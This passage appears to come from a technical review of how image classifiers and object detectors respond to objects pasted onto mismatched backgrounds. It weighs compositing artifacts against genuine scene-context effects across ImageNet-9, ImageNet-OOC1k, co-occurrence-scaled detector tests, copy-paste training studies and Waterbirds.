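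A background that fools half of all objects is more convincing evidence, because an unlucky seam with one object can't explain the result. A flaw in the background itself, such as the tiled patch or a piece of the old insect that the hand check missed, could still contribute. The missing control is a search of the same size among same-class backgrounds, which would show how many objects fail in at least one composite when the scene is suitable. Harmful backgrounds seem to be much rarer in unedited photographs. For only about 3% of test photographs, the network trained on ImageNet-9's own pictures gave the same wrong answer for the whole photograph and the background alone but recognised the object on MIXED-RAND.

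The hardest assignment of backgrounds to objects in Li's composites tests the selection problem more directly. Li used 20 classifiers to find it among 40,320 possible assignments, then tested it on 20 other classifiers. Every assignment pairs the same cut-outs and backgrounds differently, so artifacts that don't depend on the pairing cancel out when assignments are compared.

On the photographs used for the search, the hardest assignment lowered accuracy by 7.4 points compared with random assignments. This overstates the drop because the search picked the hardest of 40,320 assignments. After correcting for that, the lower bound on the drop was 1.3 points, below the 3-point minimum Li had set in advance. The better evidence comes from 1,600 new photographs, where the drop was 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2. On a third set, the drop was 7.1 points. A seam peculiar to one cut-out and one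 background would not carry over to new pictures, so such artifacts can't explain the result.

However, a fault common to a whole combination would carry over. The largest losses came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, which both leave the object without ground beneath it. When Li removed these two kinds of object and two kinds of background, the hardest remaining assignment produced losses of only 3.0 and 3.2 points on the two new sets, and neither result was reliably above the 3-point margin. So choosing the worst background may well favour impossible placements, whether these count as artifacts or as context.

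### Later uses of the matched pair

ImageNet-9's composites have stayed the same since 2020 while classifiers have changed, so we can see which part of the drop has changed with the classifiers. In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested five networks on the 3,602 test pictures in which the surroundings fill more than 30% of the frame. The last two columns are again calculated from their accuracies.

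| Network | ORIGINAL | MIXED-SAME | MIXED-RAND | Recomposition cost | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.9 | 89.6 | 83.8 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L | 95.8 | 90.7 | 76.2 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 96.9 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| EfficientNet | 95.4 | 86.2 | 76.8 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| ViT-Base | 96.5 | 89.3 | 83.7 | 7.2 | 5.6 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 has almost the same BG-gap as in 2020 (5.8 points against 6.0), but its drop from ORIGINAL to MIXED-SAME is less than half as large (6.3 points against 13.9). A likely reason is that the two groups of researchers used different trained copies of ResNet-50. The smaller set of pictures is probably not the main reason, because the figures for the IN-9L network changed much less. If the different copies explain the change, the drop from ORIGINAL to MIXED-SAME depends heavily on how a network was trained, even when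 the architecture and composites are the same. Between these two copies, the total drop from ORIGINAL to MIXED-RAND shrank from 19.9 to 12.1 points while the BG-gap hardly changed, so a smaller total drop is poor evidence that a network relies less on the scene.

Adhikari and colleagues drew their conclusions without this split. They found that ResNet-50 lost an average of 10.0 points of accuracy across ONLY-FG and the three MIXED versions, but only 2.5 points when fog, snow, motion blur, noise or pixelation was added to the original surroundings. They read this as a sign of strong reliance on context. But adding fog to the original surroundings doesn't involve a new scene or a transplanted object, and accuracy already fell by 6.3 points on MIXED-SAME, where the class of the scene stays the same. Some of the difference between 10.0 and 2.5 points therefore probably comes from recomposition.

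They also tried to measure context reliance without relying on accuracy. Attribution methods give each pixel a score for its contribution to the answer, and Adhikari and colleagues calculated the share of the total score that falls outside the object:

context share = total score outside the object / total score of the picture

For the ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L, the average share was above 60%, compared with less than 40% for the ordinary ResNet-50. This ordering agrees with the BG-gaps. The shares are hard to interpret, though, because more than 30% of the score still fell outside the object when the surroundings were plain black. Replacing the black with noise or an average colour gave similar results. They concluded that attribution methods assign importance to areas without information. But a black area is not entirely neutral for a classifier, and some attribution maps are too coarse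 to follow an outline, either of which could also explain the result. The share also barely differed between ORIGINAL and the MIXED versions, so it is a poor tool for separating scene effects from artifacts.

The BG-gap compares averages over whole test sets, but one can also compare the two composites of a single object. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, pair each MIXED-SAME picture with the MIXED-RAND picture of the same object, and keep the pair only if the object has the same position and size in both. This removes differences between objects, although the fringe can still be more visible against one background than the other.

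They use these pairs to find out where in a network the background takes effect. The classifier processes both pictures. At a chosen layer, they take the numbers at the background positions in the MIXED-RAND run, copy them into the MIXED-SAME run, and let the remaining layers finish. The share of the background's effect that this exchange reproduces is

W = (s − e) / (s − r)

where s is the classifier's raw score for its original answer on MIXED-SAME, r is the score for the same answer on MIXED-RAND, and e is the score after the exchange. Suppose the scores are 8, 5 and 5.6 (the numbers are invented). Then W = 2.4 / 3 = 0.8, so replacing the background's numbers at that layer has 80% of the effect of replacing the background in the picture.

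Wang and Lu worked mostly with two other collections of composites: Waterbirds, which places birds on land or water, and UrbanCars, which places cars in urban or rural scenes. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, W eventually fell to 0.2 or lower and stayed there for at least three consecutive layers. This stretch began at a median of 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, exchanging the numbers at the background's own positions no longer removed most of the background's influence. A method that keeps only the features at the object's positions in a late layer may therefore still include a good deal of information about the scene.

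A matched-paste control, which replaced the background with another of the same kind, such as one stretch of water with another, didn't produce the same pattern. Across 2,312 pairs, the depths at which W stayed low under two methods of choosing replacement backgrounds had a rank correlation of 0.79 and a median difference of 11% of the network's depth. The choice of background thus affects the exact depth, but pairs that reached the threshold early with one method tended to do so with the other.

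The selection of pairs limits how well such a study can measure how common context reliance is. Wang and Lu kept a pair only if changing the background lowered the score by at least 0.5, so every pair shows an effect by construction. Some pairs may pass because the new background makes the object's edge look worse. To guard against this, they inspected 100 pairs for each dataset and editing method, and revised the method if more than 5% had a conspicuous seam, halo or other fault. Inspectors can spot a halo but are likely to miss mismatched noise or compression.

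For ImageNet-9, ONLY-FG serves as a second reference, so each MIXED-SAME picture can be compared with the same object on a random scene and on a plain black background. If both comparisons give the same result, that result is unlikely to depend on the contents of one donor background. However, both references use the same GrabCut outline of the object, so their agreement can't rule out an effect of the outline.

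## Graded mismatch with statistical adjustment for artifacts

Instead of comparing two kinds of background, as ImageNet-9 does, Bersch and colleagues and Zlotnikov and colleagues paste objects onto backgrounds spread along a scale, from close matches to remote ones. Every picture on such a scale is a composite. Accuracy at distance d is then

accuracy(d) = a − p(d) − c(d)

where a is the accuracy on original photographs, p(d) is the accuracy lost to pasting at that distance, and c(d) is the accuracy lost to the scene. If pasting costs the same at every distance, it lowers the whole curve without tilting it. An artifact can explain a fall in accuracy along the scale only if it becomes more common, or does more harm, as the mismatch grows.

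Researchers can measure whether an artifact becomes more common as mismatch increases. It's much harder to check whether the artifact does more harm, because every picture contains artifacts and there is no artifact-free curve for comparison.

### A distance scale from classifier weights

Bersch and colleagues' collection of composites is called ImageNet-OOC1k. To put a number on the distance between an object and a background, they used the weights of existing classifiers. A classifier's last layer holds a list of weights for each category. It multiplies the picture's features (another list of numbers) by those weights and adds up the results to get the category's score. Categories that a classifier treats as similar end up with similar lists, so the distance between categories i and j can be defined as

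D(i, j) = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (|u_i| |u_j|)

where u_i is the list of weights for category i. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so the distance is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues computed these distances for ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. The nearest neighbours of "hen" are other birds, and those of "holster" are weapons.

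They made each background by removing the object from a photograph with inpainting, repeating the step where necessary and keeping only results that passed a visual inspection. The distance assigned to a composite is the distance between the pasted object's category and the removed object's category, and it takes no other account of the scene. For each background, they ranked the categories from nearest to farthest.

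The study used 260 backgrounds, ten from each of 26 groups such as sea, snow, road and table, and combined them with up to four cut-outs from each of 918 categories. This gave 953,862 composites, which were run through 35 models. A random procedure set each object's size, position, rotation and brightness without regard to rank. Average accuracy fell by 14.46 points from the nearest 25 ranks to the farthest 25, and each model's accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points.

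### Testing whether artifacts grow with distance

Random placement should keep artifacts from varying with distance, but they might still vary because cut-outs from different categories have different shapes. Bersch and colleagues therefore measured 18 properties of the composites, including the object's position, its size and the complexity of its outline. None had an absolute correlation with rank above 0.027.

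They also estimated how much of the accuracy loss each property could account for, by multiplying its change between the two ends of the scale by the change in accuracy that usually goes with each unit of it. The largest loss attributed to any single property was 0.38 of the 14.46 points, for the object's bounding box, which covered 20.5% of the picture at the near end and 20.2% at the far end. These estimates can't be added up, because the properties overlap (a wider object also has a larger box).

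Regression can hold several properties fixed at once. The simplest version scores each answer as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, then fits a straight line to the scores against rank, so the slope is the change in accuracy per 100 ranks. With the object's size added to the regression, for example, the slope describes how accuracy changes with rank among objects of equal size. The table gives the median slope over the 35 models and the median share of each model's original slope that remained after adjustment.

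| What the regression holds fixed | Slope (points per 100 ranks) | Share of slope retained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.929 | 100% |
| Position and size | −0.979 | 105.5% |
| Position, size and background | −0.977 | 104.4% |
| Position, size, background and cut-out | −0.608 | 66.5% |
| Position, size, background and the cut-out's accuracy on plain fills | −0.782 | 87.1% |

Controlling for position and size made the slope slightly steeper, so they weren't producing the decline. The regression controls for the background by giving each of the 260 backgrounds its own baseline, so a cluttered background lowers that baseline rather than affecting the slope. This made little difference, as expected when each background appears across nearly the full range of ranks.

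Giving each cut-out its own baseline had a much larger effect, removing a third of the slope. The regression then compares each cut-out only with itself on nearer and farther backgrounds. Part of the raw decline therefore came from which objects were at the far end. Some categories may be far from most others and also hard to recognise anywhere, which would lower accuracy at the far end even if scenes had no effect. The separate baselines also absorb the average harm from a cut-out's own faults, such as a bad mask or a fringe of its old background.

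The last row replaces these baselines with a direct measure of difficulty, each model's accuracy on the same cut-out against black, white and noise. More of the slope remains, perhaps because the measure is crude. It uses one picture per fill, so it can take only four values, from none right to all three right. It also misses faults that matter only in a real scene, such as a ragged edge that looks like foliage. The safer figure for the question of artifacts is 66.5%. Even with the adjustment that gives that figure, all 35 models had a negative slope with a 95% confidence interval entirely below zero.

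A straight line describes these data only roughly. A slope of −0.929 implies a fall of about 9 points between the centres of the first and last groups of ranks, but the observed fall was 14.46 points, so accuracy must change faster near at least one end. Bersch and colleagues therefore also estimated the change separately for 40 groups of 25 ranks. With position, size, background and cut-out held fixed, accuracy still fell almost without interruption, by 9.93 points in total.

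None of these regressions included a measure of the seam, so they rebuilt 30,000 composites from 3,000 cut-outs and measured the jump in brightness and colour across each object's edge, along with how abruptly brightness changed nearby. They expressed each value relative to the same region of the bare background, so that a busy background wouldn't count as a bad seam. Adding these measurements to the regression that had separate baselines for backgrounds and cut-outs changed the slope from −0.585 to −0.583. Hard edges and visible colour fringes are therefore unlikely to explain the decline.

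The regressions used for the adjustment assume that a given seam lowers accuracy by the same amount at every distance, and more measurements of this kind wouldn't remove that limitation. If seams instead make classifiers rely more on the scene, as in the interaction described earlier, the decline in unedited photographs could be smaller than the 9.93 points found in composites.

### Balancing objects and backgrounds by design

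Li balances how objects and backgrounds are paired, which achieves much of what the separate baselines achieve through regression. The test crosses eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background, using 100 cut-outs of each kind of object and 100 crops of each kind of background. Every cut-out appears once on each kind of background, and every crop appears once behind each kind of object, which gives 6,400 composites.

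An assignment gives each kind of object a different kind of background, so any two assignments contain the same 800 cut-outs and the same 800 crops. The effects of a hard cut-out or a cluttered background therefore largely cancel when assignments are compared. The objects' size and position are fixed, so they can't differ between assignments.

Each cut-out also comes with three control images: the object on a grey background, the original view, and the object pasted back onto its own surroundings. Comparing the last two checks for pasting artifacts, as described earlier.

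Li divided the 40 classifiers into a selection group, used to find the hardest assignment, and an evaluation group, used to measure it. Without separate groups, the hardest assignment might only reflect quirks of the classifiers used to find it. To form the groups, Li sorted the classifiers by ImageNet accuracy, paired them in that order, and flipped a coin to decide which classifier in each pair went to which group.

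On new photographs, the 14 evaluation classifiers that passed the pasting check averaged 50.3% accuracy over 200 random assignments and 43.7% on the hardest assignment, the 6.6-point drop reported earlier. Only two of the random assignments came within one point of that drop. All 14 classifiers lost accuracy, and those with lower ImageNet accuracy tended to lose more. When Li repeated the procedure with 200 different splits of the classifiers, the drop ranged from 5.8 to 7.6 points.

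The drop persisted on new photographs, which is already evidence against accidental clashes between one cut-out and one background. Li tested this further by reshuffling the individual pictures within each combination of object and background type, so that a car still appeared on clouds but on a different photograph of clouds. This time Li measured the drop for all 20 evaluation classifiers, against the average over all 64 combinations. It went from 6.5 to 7.0 points, a change well within the uncertainty. But neither new photographs nor reshuffling can remove a fault common to a whole combination, such as the lack of ground under a truck placed on the sea.

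Evaluation classifiers trained only on ImageNet lost 7.2 points on the new photographs, while the five trained on additional data lost 4.6. Broader training may reduce reliance on context. It could also make a classifier less sensitive to impossible placements, and Li's composites can't be used to separate the two effects.

### What the adjustments leave mixed together

Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate how well an object and a scene fit visually from how well they fit in meaning. A snowplow pasted onto a coral reef, for example, doesn't belong there, and it also lacks the blue cast and soft light of an underwater photograph. The baselines account for the snowplow's average difficulty over all backgrounds and the reef's average difficulty over all objects, but not for the difficulty specific to this pair. Objects and scenes from distant categories probably differ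 more often in light, sharpness and camera distance, so part of the adjusted decline may come from these visual mismatches.

The way the scale is built suggests why accuracy should fall along it. Suppose the scenery left after removing an object of category j shifts the picture's features in the direction of u_j. The score of the pasted object's category i then changes in proportion to u_i · u_j, which is larger for near categories than for far ones. The scene therefore raises the scores of far objects less, or even lowers them. This favours a true context effect, because there is no obvious reason for an ordinary seam to shift the features toward the category of the removed object.

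But leftover traces of the removed object would push the features in the same direction. A person inspecting an inpainted background may miss traces that a network can use. A separate baseline for each background doesn't correct for these traces either, because they help near categories and hurt far ones. They may also account for some of the 13.3% accuracy on backgrounds alone.

Although the scale was built from classifiers, the decline in accuracy along it doesn't depend on testing a model against its own weights. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points for the eight of 35 tested models that had contributed weights to the scale, and it still fell by 13.3 points for the 21 models from unrelated families. Bersch and colleagues also built a new scale from three networks trained without labels, and added to each a final layer trained on ImageNet's categories. Accuracy fell by 12.0 points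 along that scale.

This finding depends on how distance is defined. When the same composites were re-ranked by how similar photographs of the two categories look to one of these networks, accuracy fell and then rose again, ending about 2 points above where it started. Ranking by the number of steps between the two categories in WordNet also gave a U-shaped curve. A language encoder's distances between the category names gave a curve that ended above its start for most models. The finding therefore applies to categories that classifiers learn to separate, and may not hold for other ideas of what makes a scene unusual. Nobody has checked whether people judge these distances the same way.

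The decline is also an average over backgrounds with different trends. For each of the 260 backgrounds, Bersch and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between distance and accuracy. It was negative for 184 and positive for 76, including 25 where accuracy rose strongly with distance. Nature scenes mostly had negative correlations, while positive ones were more common for rooms, roads and other human surroundings. Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes may create stronger expectations about what belongs in them.

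These correlations could also arise because some objects are easier to recognise than others. The analysis uses raw accuracy, without a baseline for each cut-out. Nature photographs in ImageNet often show animals, so other animals will tend to be near those backgrounds and manufactured objects far from them. For a living room, the order is roughly reversed. If cut-out animals were easier to recognise than cut-out tools and furniture, accuracy would fall with distance in forests and rise with distance in living rooms, even if no classifier used the scene. Repeating the analysis with a baseline for each cut-out would show how many of the 76 positive correlations remain.

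### A co-occurrence scale for detectors

Zlotnikov and colleagues measure mismatch by how often an object and a scene occur together. Their score is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(o, s) = log₂[P(o, s) / (P(o) P(s))] / (−log₂ P(o, s))

P(o) is the share of photographs containing object o, P(s) is the share showing scene s, and P(o, s) is the share with both. If the object and the scene each occur in 10% of photographs, they would occur together in 1% by chance. If they occur together in 5%, the numerator is log₂ 5, or 2.32, the denominator is 4.32, and the score is 0.54. A score of 0 means they occur together as often as expected by chance. The score reaches 1 if neither occurs without the other and approaches −1 if they never occur together.

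They estimated these shares by running a detector for COCO's 80 kinds of object on about 1.8 million photographs from Places365, a collection sorted into 365 kinds of scene. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with a pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden. A detector that uses context may find a larger share of the pizzas present in pizzerias than elsewhere, which would inflate the highest scores. Scores computed from the five tested detectors correlated with the original scores at 0.68 to 0.78, but those detectors could have the same bias.

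For the composites, they used only backgrounds without detectable objects, so that they could attribute any box to the objects from the original photograph. Besides the trimming and brightness matching described earlier, they blurred the mask's edge slightly and the whole object faintly to soften conspicuous detail.

In their main test, Zlotnikov and colleagues took the object from each of 1,079 single-object COCO photographs and placed it on 30 backgrounds spread along the scale. Compared with the original photographs, missed detections rose by 90% for the least affected detector and 227% for the most affected. The total number of boxes fell by 31% to 44%, and the number of false boxes by 33% to 61%. The researchers call this pattern suppression, meaning that the detectors left objects out instead of mistaking them for something else.

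False boxes may have dropped simply because backgrounds chosen to contain no detectable objects offer fewer occasions for them. The rise in missed detections is also hard to interpret on its own, because it is measured between photographs and composites and so includes the effect of pasting. The averages give equal weight to equal stretches of the NPMI scale, so the thinly populated extremes count heavily.

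A further analysis tested whether the detectors had found the missed objects but given them too little confidence. An object had a candidate if any box with a confidence of at least 0.01 overlapped it well enough. The analysis used photographs with one or more objects and measured one object in each. The changes below are relative to the original photographs, and the change in confidence covers only objects that had a candidate both before and after the edit.

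| Fifth of object–scene pairs | NPMI | Change in share of objects with a candidate | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least compatible | −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second | −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle | −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth | −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Most compatible | 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Confidence barely changed for the objects that still had a candidate. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered some of the missed objects, but a substantial gap remained even with the threshold near zero.

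### How much of the loss comes from pasting

The smallest loss in the table, 3.6% in the middle fifth, is an upper limit on the loss caused by pasting if pasting causes the same loss in every fifth and a new scene never makes an object easier to find than its original scene did. Under these assumptions, the middle fifth's loss is the loss from pasting plus any loss from the new scene. Comparing the fifths with each other requires only the first assumption. If it holds, the scene accounts for the extra 18.9 points of loss in the least compatible fifth, compared with the middle one.

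The assumption that new scenes never help looks doubtful. When Zlotnikov and colleagues chose backgrounds by how often the object and scene appeared together in COCO's captions, three of the five detectors missed fewer pasted objects than original ones, by 2% to 15%. One detector also missed slightly fewer objects against plain-coloured backgrounds. An empty background can evidently make an object easier to find, enough to outweigh any harm from pasting. If the middle scenes helped by 4 points, the harm from pasting would be 7.6% rather than 3.6%.

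For comparison, a deliberately meaningless scale scored backgrounds by how much spelling two captions shared, one naming the object and the scene and the other naming only the object. The resulting curves were flat, yet the detectors still missed 40% to 126% more objects than in the original photographs. A rise in missed detections after a background swap is therefore weak evidence about compatibility, and the evidence comes instead from how the misses vary along a meaningful scale.

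To test whether blending produced that variation, Zlotnikov and colleagues rebuilt the 32,370 single-object composites in five ways. The simplest was a raw copy and paste. The others added trimming, then a soft edge, then brightness matching and a faint blur, and finally stronger versions of all four steps, with brightness changes of up to 30%. The size of the losses changed with the blending, but the curves kept roughly the same shape, as expected if edge artifacts add about the same loss in every scene. They didn't estimate how much the slopes differed, so they could have missed a moderate interaction. None of the five versions corrected the direction of the light, the missing shadows or the perspective.

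The check on unedited photographs has none of these faults. A scene classifier labelled each photograph, and 36,335 labelled objects from COCO were sorted into fifths by NPMI. Compared with the middle fifth, the detectors' average precision, a measure that combines missed objects and false boxes, was 23% to 35% lower in the least compatible fifth, and missed detections were 29% to 66% higher. In the most compatible fifth, average precision was 6% to 14% lower than in the middle fifth, and missed detections were 8% to 23% higher.

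Compositing artifacts cannot explain these differences, but each fifth contains different objects. A cup in a crowded kitchen is highly compatible with the scene, but it is also small and partly hidden. Objects in unusual scenes may be smaller or seen from odd angles. The objects can also affect the scene labels, since a close-up of a pizza looks like a picture of a pizzeria.

The composites have the opposite weakness, because they compare an object with itself but contain artifacts. Neither weakness easily explains why both tests show a large loss in the least compatible scenes, so that loss probably reflects a true context effect. Both tests show a smaller loss in highly compatible scenes, which either weakness could more easily explain.

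### A steady decline and a peak in the middle

The classifiers in ImageNet-OOC1k did best on the nearest backgrounds, while the detectors in ContextShift did best in moderately compatible scenes. The difference between the two scales may be enough to explain this. On the ImageNet-OOC1k scale, a pond that once held a duck is close to a goose because classifiers give the two birds similar weights. The same pond would be rated by NPMI according to how often birds appear at ponds. Bersch and colleagues' results show that changing the scale can change the shape of the accuracy curve even when the pictures and models stay the same. However, accuracy on their alternative scales was lowest in the middle, so they don't reproduce the detectors' peak. Ranking the ImageNet-OOC1k composites by NPMI would test the explanation more directly.

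The tasks also differ. A classifier has to name the object, and scenery that suggests a similar category may raise the right answer's score. A detector also has to separate the object from its surroundings, and a typical scene may contain more shapes and textures that resemble the object. How the backgrounds were selected could also matter. Many typical kitchens contain objects that a detector can find, so a kitchen without any may be unusual, and some of the "most compatible" scenes may be less typical than their scores suggest.

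Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that highly compatible scenes expose errors in lighting, scale and arrangement. Their blending test gives little support to average brightness as the cause, since the curves kept the same shape both without brightness matching and with strong matching. Wrong scale and light direction remain possible causes, though neither can explain the dip in unedited photographs.

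ImageNet-OOC1k gives some further reason for doubt, because accuracy was highest on the nearest backgrounds even though the objects had arbitrary sizes and positions. This evidence is only indirect, since a background from a nearby category isn't necessarily a typical place for the object. A better test would resize the detectors' pasted objects to fit each scene's perspective. If wrong scale causes the dip, resizing should shrink it in the most compatible scenes but leave most of the loss in the least compatible ones.

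## Training models on pasted images

A model might fail on composites because it has never seen one, and retraining can test this. If unfamiliar paste marks cause the failures, the model should stop failing after training on composites of any kind, even if every training object appears in a suitable scene. If the scene causes the failures, training on composites should help only when the scene in them no longer predicts the label.

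Retraining changes the model, so a retrained model's success is only indirect evidence about why the original failed. Many of these experiments also aimed to produce more training examples with little effort by pasting objects into pictures, and then tested the model on ordinary photographs. Random pasting helps accuracy on those photographs by making the training examples more varied, but hurts it by weakening a useful cue from the scene.

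### Detectors that learn the seam

In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) trained detectors to find particular products, such as one brand of cereal. They counted it as an error when a detector marked a different brand. They had 600 photographs of each product from different angles, and they cut the products out and pasted them at random positions onto indoor scenes to make about 6,000 training pictures. They then tested the detectors on 11 products in unedited kitchen photographs.

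In a training set like this, every product has a seam around it and nothing else does, so a detector can do well in training by detecting seams. It then does worse on real photographs, which have no seams. Dwibedi and colleagues tried to make the seams uninformative by varying how they blended the objects. The table gives average precision.

| How the training pictures were blended | Average precision (%) |
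|---|---|
| No blending | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending | 58.4 |
| A mixture of methods | 72.4 |
| The same scene repeated with different methods | 73.7 |
| The same, plus pasted distractors | 76.2 |

When the same product appears in the same place with several kinds of edge, no single kind is a reliable clue. The distractors are other pasted products that the detector has to ignore, so a seam no longer guarantees a target. They also clutter the scenes, which may account for some of the 2.5-point gain. The 1.3-point gain from repeating the same scene could be chance, since Dwibedi and colleagues didn't report how much accuracy varies between training runs.

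Smoother edges alone aren't enough. Poisson blending did worse than no blending, lowering average precision for one brand of rice from 57.7% to 20.7%. It also changes the object's colours, which matter when the task is to tell packages apart.

Training on composites teaches a model to ignore paste marks only if the marks carry no information about the answer. This is a bigger problem for detectors than for classifiers. If every object in every category has a seam, the seam shows a detector where the object is but doesn't help a classifier choose a category. Training on composites remained in use, and *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) applied it to five detectors as a strong baseline, with the blending method among the settings to tune.

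### Pasting in the right place and the wrong place

Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, tried the same approach on general categories such as cows and boats. Random pasting didn't improve on training without pasting, with any blending method they used, with or without distractors. Either misplaced objects or the artifacts could explain this.

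To find out which, they cut out each training object, enlarged it by 20% to 50% and blended it back over the original. This gives the object a cut edge but keeps it in its original scene. In the extended version, they also changed the object's colour slightly to imitate a difference in lighting. For comparison, they pasted other objects into places where their context network expected objects of the same category. This network guesses a hidden object's category from its surroundings.

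They trained a separate detector for each of 20 categories, using 1,464 photographs, and tested it on 4,952 unedited ones. These are the averages from the extended version, over three training runs:

| Pasting during training | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0 |
| Random places | 56.9 |
| Enlarged, in the object's own place | 59.7 |
| Places chosen by the context network | 64.0 |

Dvornik and colleagues concluded that artifacts matter little and context matters a lot. But re-pasting objects in place, like Li's check with objects returned to their own surroundings, is a fairly weak test of artifacts, because the light and any fringe of the old background still match the scene. Enlarging the objects also lets the detector train on more varied sizes, and that benefit could hide a small loss from the cut edges.

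The difference between random and context-guided pasting is better evidence of a true context effect. Both methods paste objects from other photographs, with mismatched lighting and edge fringes, but guided pasting did 7.1 points better. Some of this gain may come from the object's size rather than the scene, because the context network chooses a box and the object has to fill at least 80% of it. Objects pasted in suitable places therefore tend to be a suitable size too.

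Random pasting causes a small loss of 1.1 points. Most of it comes from tables, which fell from 61.0% to 45.3%, while birds rose from 48.8% to 55.1%. The difference makes some sense if birds appear in many kinds of scene and tables mostly appear in dining rooms.

A harsher experiment removed every photograph containing the target category from the training set and replaced its objects with copies pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. Across five categories, average precision fell from 50.7% to 33.8%. (The published table gives the starting average as 48.7%, but its five columns average 50.7%.) The detectors might have learned to look for seams, since all their examples had them, but seams alone are unlikely to explain a 17-point drop. Every object also had a cut edge in the in-place version, and average precision there was 51.6%. The seams were probably fainter in that version, though, because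 each object stayed in its own scene.

Dvornik and colleagues also repeated the comparison on COCO with the Mask R-CNN detector. It scored 38.6% without pasting, 36.9% with random pasting and 39.1% with guided pasting. They got the last result by lowering the probability of pasting from one half to zero during training, partly to limit the damage from artifacts. With a constant probability, guided pasting didn't help. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that artifacts are harmless.

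### When random pasting helps

In *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020) got the opposite result on COCO. They took two training photographs, resized each by a random amount, and pasted a random selection of objects from one onto the other. Average precision rose by 1.0 to 1.5 points in all seven detectors they tested, and pasting without blending worked about as well as pasting with it.

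The two studies differed in training length and image resizing, but these differences don't fully explain their results. Ghiasi and colleagues trained for up to 576 passes through the data, while Dvornik and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN for at most about 50. But Ghiasi and colleagues already saw a gain after 24 to 36 passes. They also resized images over a much wider range, from 0.1 to 2 times the original size, yet pasting helped even more with the ordinary range of 0.8 to 1.25.

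Their pasting may also have kept some context. Their formula uses a mask to copy the chosen objects from one photograph onto the other. If a single mask covers all of the objects, a tennis player and a racket selected together would keep their relative positions and sizes. Dvornik and colleagues, by contrast, pasted at most two objects into a picture and chose them individually. Neither group tested whether pasting objects together preserves context, so this is a guess.

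The training images help explain why blending mattered a lot in Dwibedi and colleagues' experiments but little in Ghiasi and colleagues'. Every training object in the product pictures was pasted. The COCO images also contained ordinary objects that the detector had to find, and it would have missed many of them if it had relied on seams.

Ghiasi and colleagues concluded that choosing where to paste objects doesn't require modeling the surroundings. That may be right as practical advice, but it doesn't show that detectors ignore context. Random pasting could help even a detector that relies on the scene, if the extra variety helps more than the weakened context cue hurts. They also didn't test context-guided pasting in the same setup, so it might have helped more than random pasting.

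### Equal exposure to paste marks

ImageNet-9 allows a cleaner comparison because it has two sets of composites, one with backgrounds from the object's own class and one with backgrounds from a random class. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on each set and on the original photographs, then tested every network on all three sets of images. The last two columns are calculated from the networks' accuracies.

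| Training pictures | ORIGINAL | MIXED-SAME | MIXED-RAND | Recomposition cost | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORIGINAL | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 12.2 | 20.2 |
| MIXED-SAME | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 0.6 | 23.0 |
| MIXED-RAND | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 1.9 | −0.2 |

The MIXED-SAME and MIXED-RAND networks were both trained on images with rough outlines, scraps of old background and tiled patches. The main difference is that the background predicted the label in MIXED-SAME but not in MIXED-RAND. When tested on random backgrounds, the MIXED-SAME network scored 51.4% and the MIXED-RAND network 71.5%. Unfamiliar paste marks can't explain the lower score, because the MIXED-SAME network had been trained on them. It also scored slightly lower than the network trained without composites.

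This is close to what the context explanation predicts. Another possible explanation is that the MIXED-RAND network learned to tolerate odd edges, since some artifacts are more visible in mismatched scenes and only that network saw many such cases in training. But it also scored close to chance on backgrounds alone, so it had also learned to make little use of the scenery.

The model also doesn't seem to rely on the seam to find the object. If it did, its accuracy should be lower on the original photographs, which have no seams, but it scored 73.2% on them, slightly higher than on either set of composites.

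Training on MIXED-SAME reduced the accuracy lost to recomposition from 12.2 points to 0.6, almost entirely because accuracy on the original photographs fell by 11 points. Accuracy on MIXED-SAME itself rose by only 0.6 points, so the smaller loss does not show that training solved the artifact problem.

If the only problem were that paste marks are unfamiliar, training on them should have helped much more. Perhaps the composites contain less information, because the unchecked training masks cut off parts of some objects and the new backgrounds lack some of the original context. Alternatively, familiarity may have helped, but the composites were worse training material and the two effects cancelled out.

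On ordinary photographs, the MIXED-RAND network was only 1.8 points less accurate than the MIXED-SAME network, while on random backgrounds it was 20.1 points more accurate. This suggests that much of the BG-gap comes from misleading scenes rather than from the loss of helpful ones. The comparison doesn't cleanly separate these effects, though, because a network that can't use the scene in training may also learn more about the object.

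### Waterbirds

Waterbirds, the dataset Wang and Lu used, applies the same idea to training and testing. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to classify each pasted bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background, water or land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

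Every image is a composite, so the classifier is trained on images with paste marks, and these marks don't indicate the kind of bird because both kinds have them. Networks trained in the usual way still make many more errors when the bird and background don't match, especially with waterbirds on land backgrounds. These errors are hard to attribute to pasting itself.

As with ImageNet-9, artifacts specific to a mismatch are harder to rule out, since few training pictures are mismatched. One could test this by training on equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background, but that would also remove the link between the two, so any improvement could come from either change.

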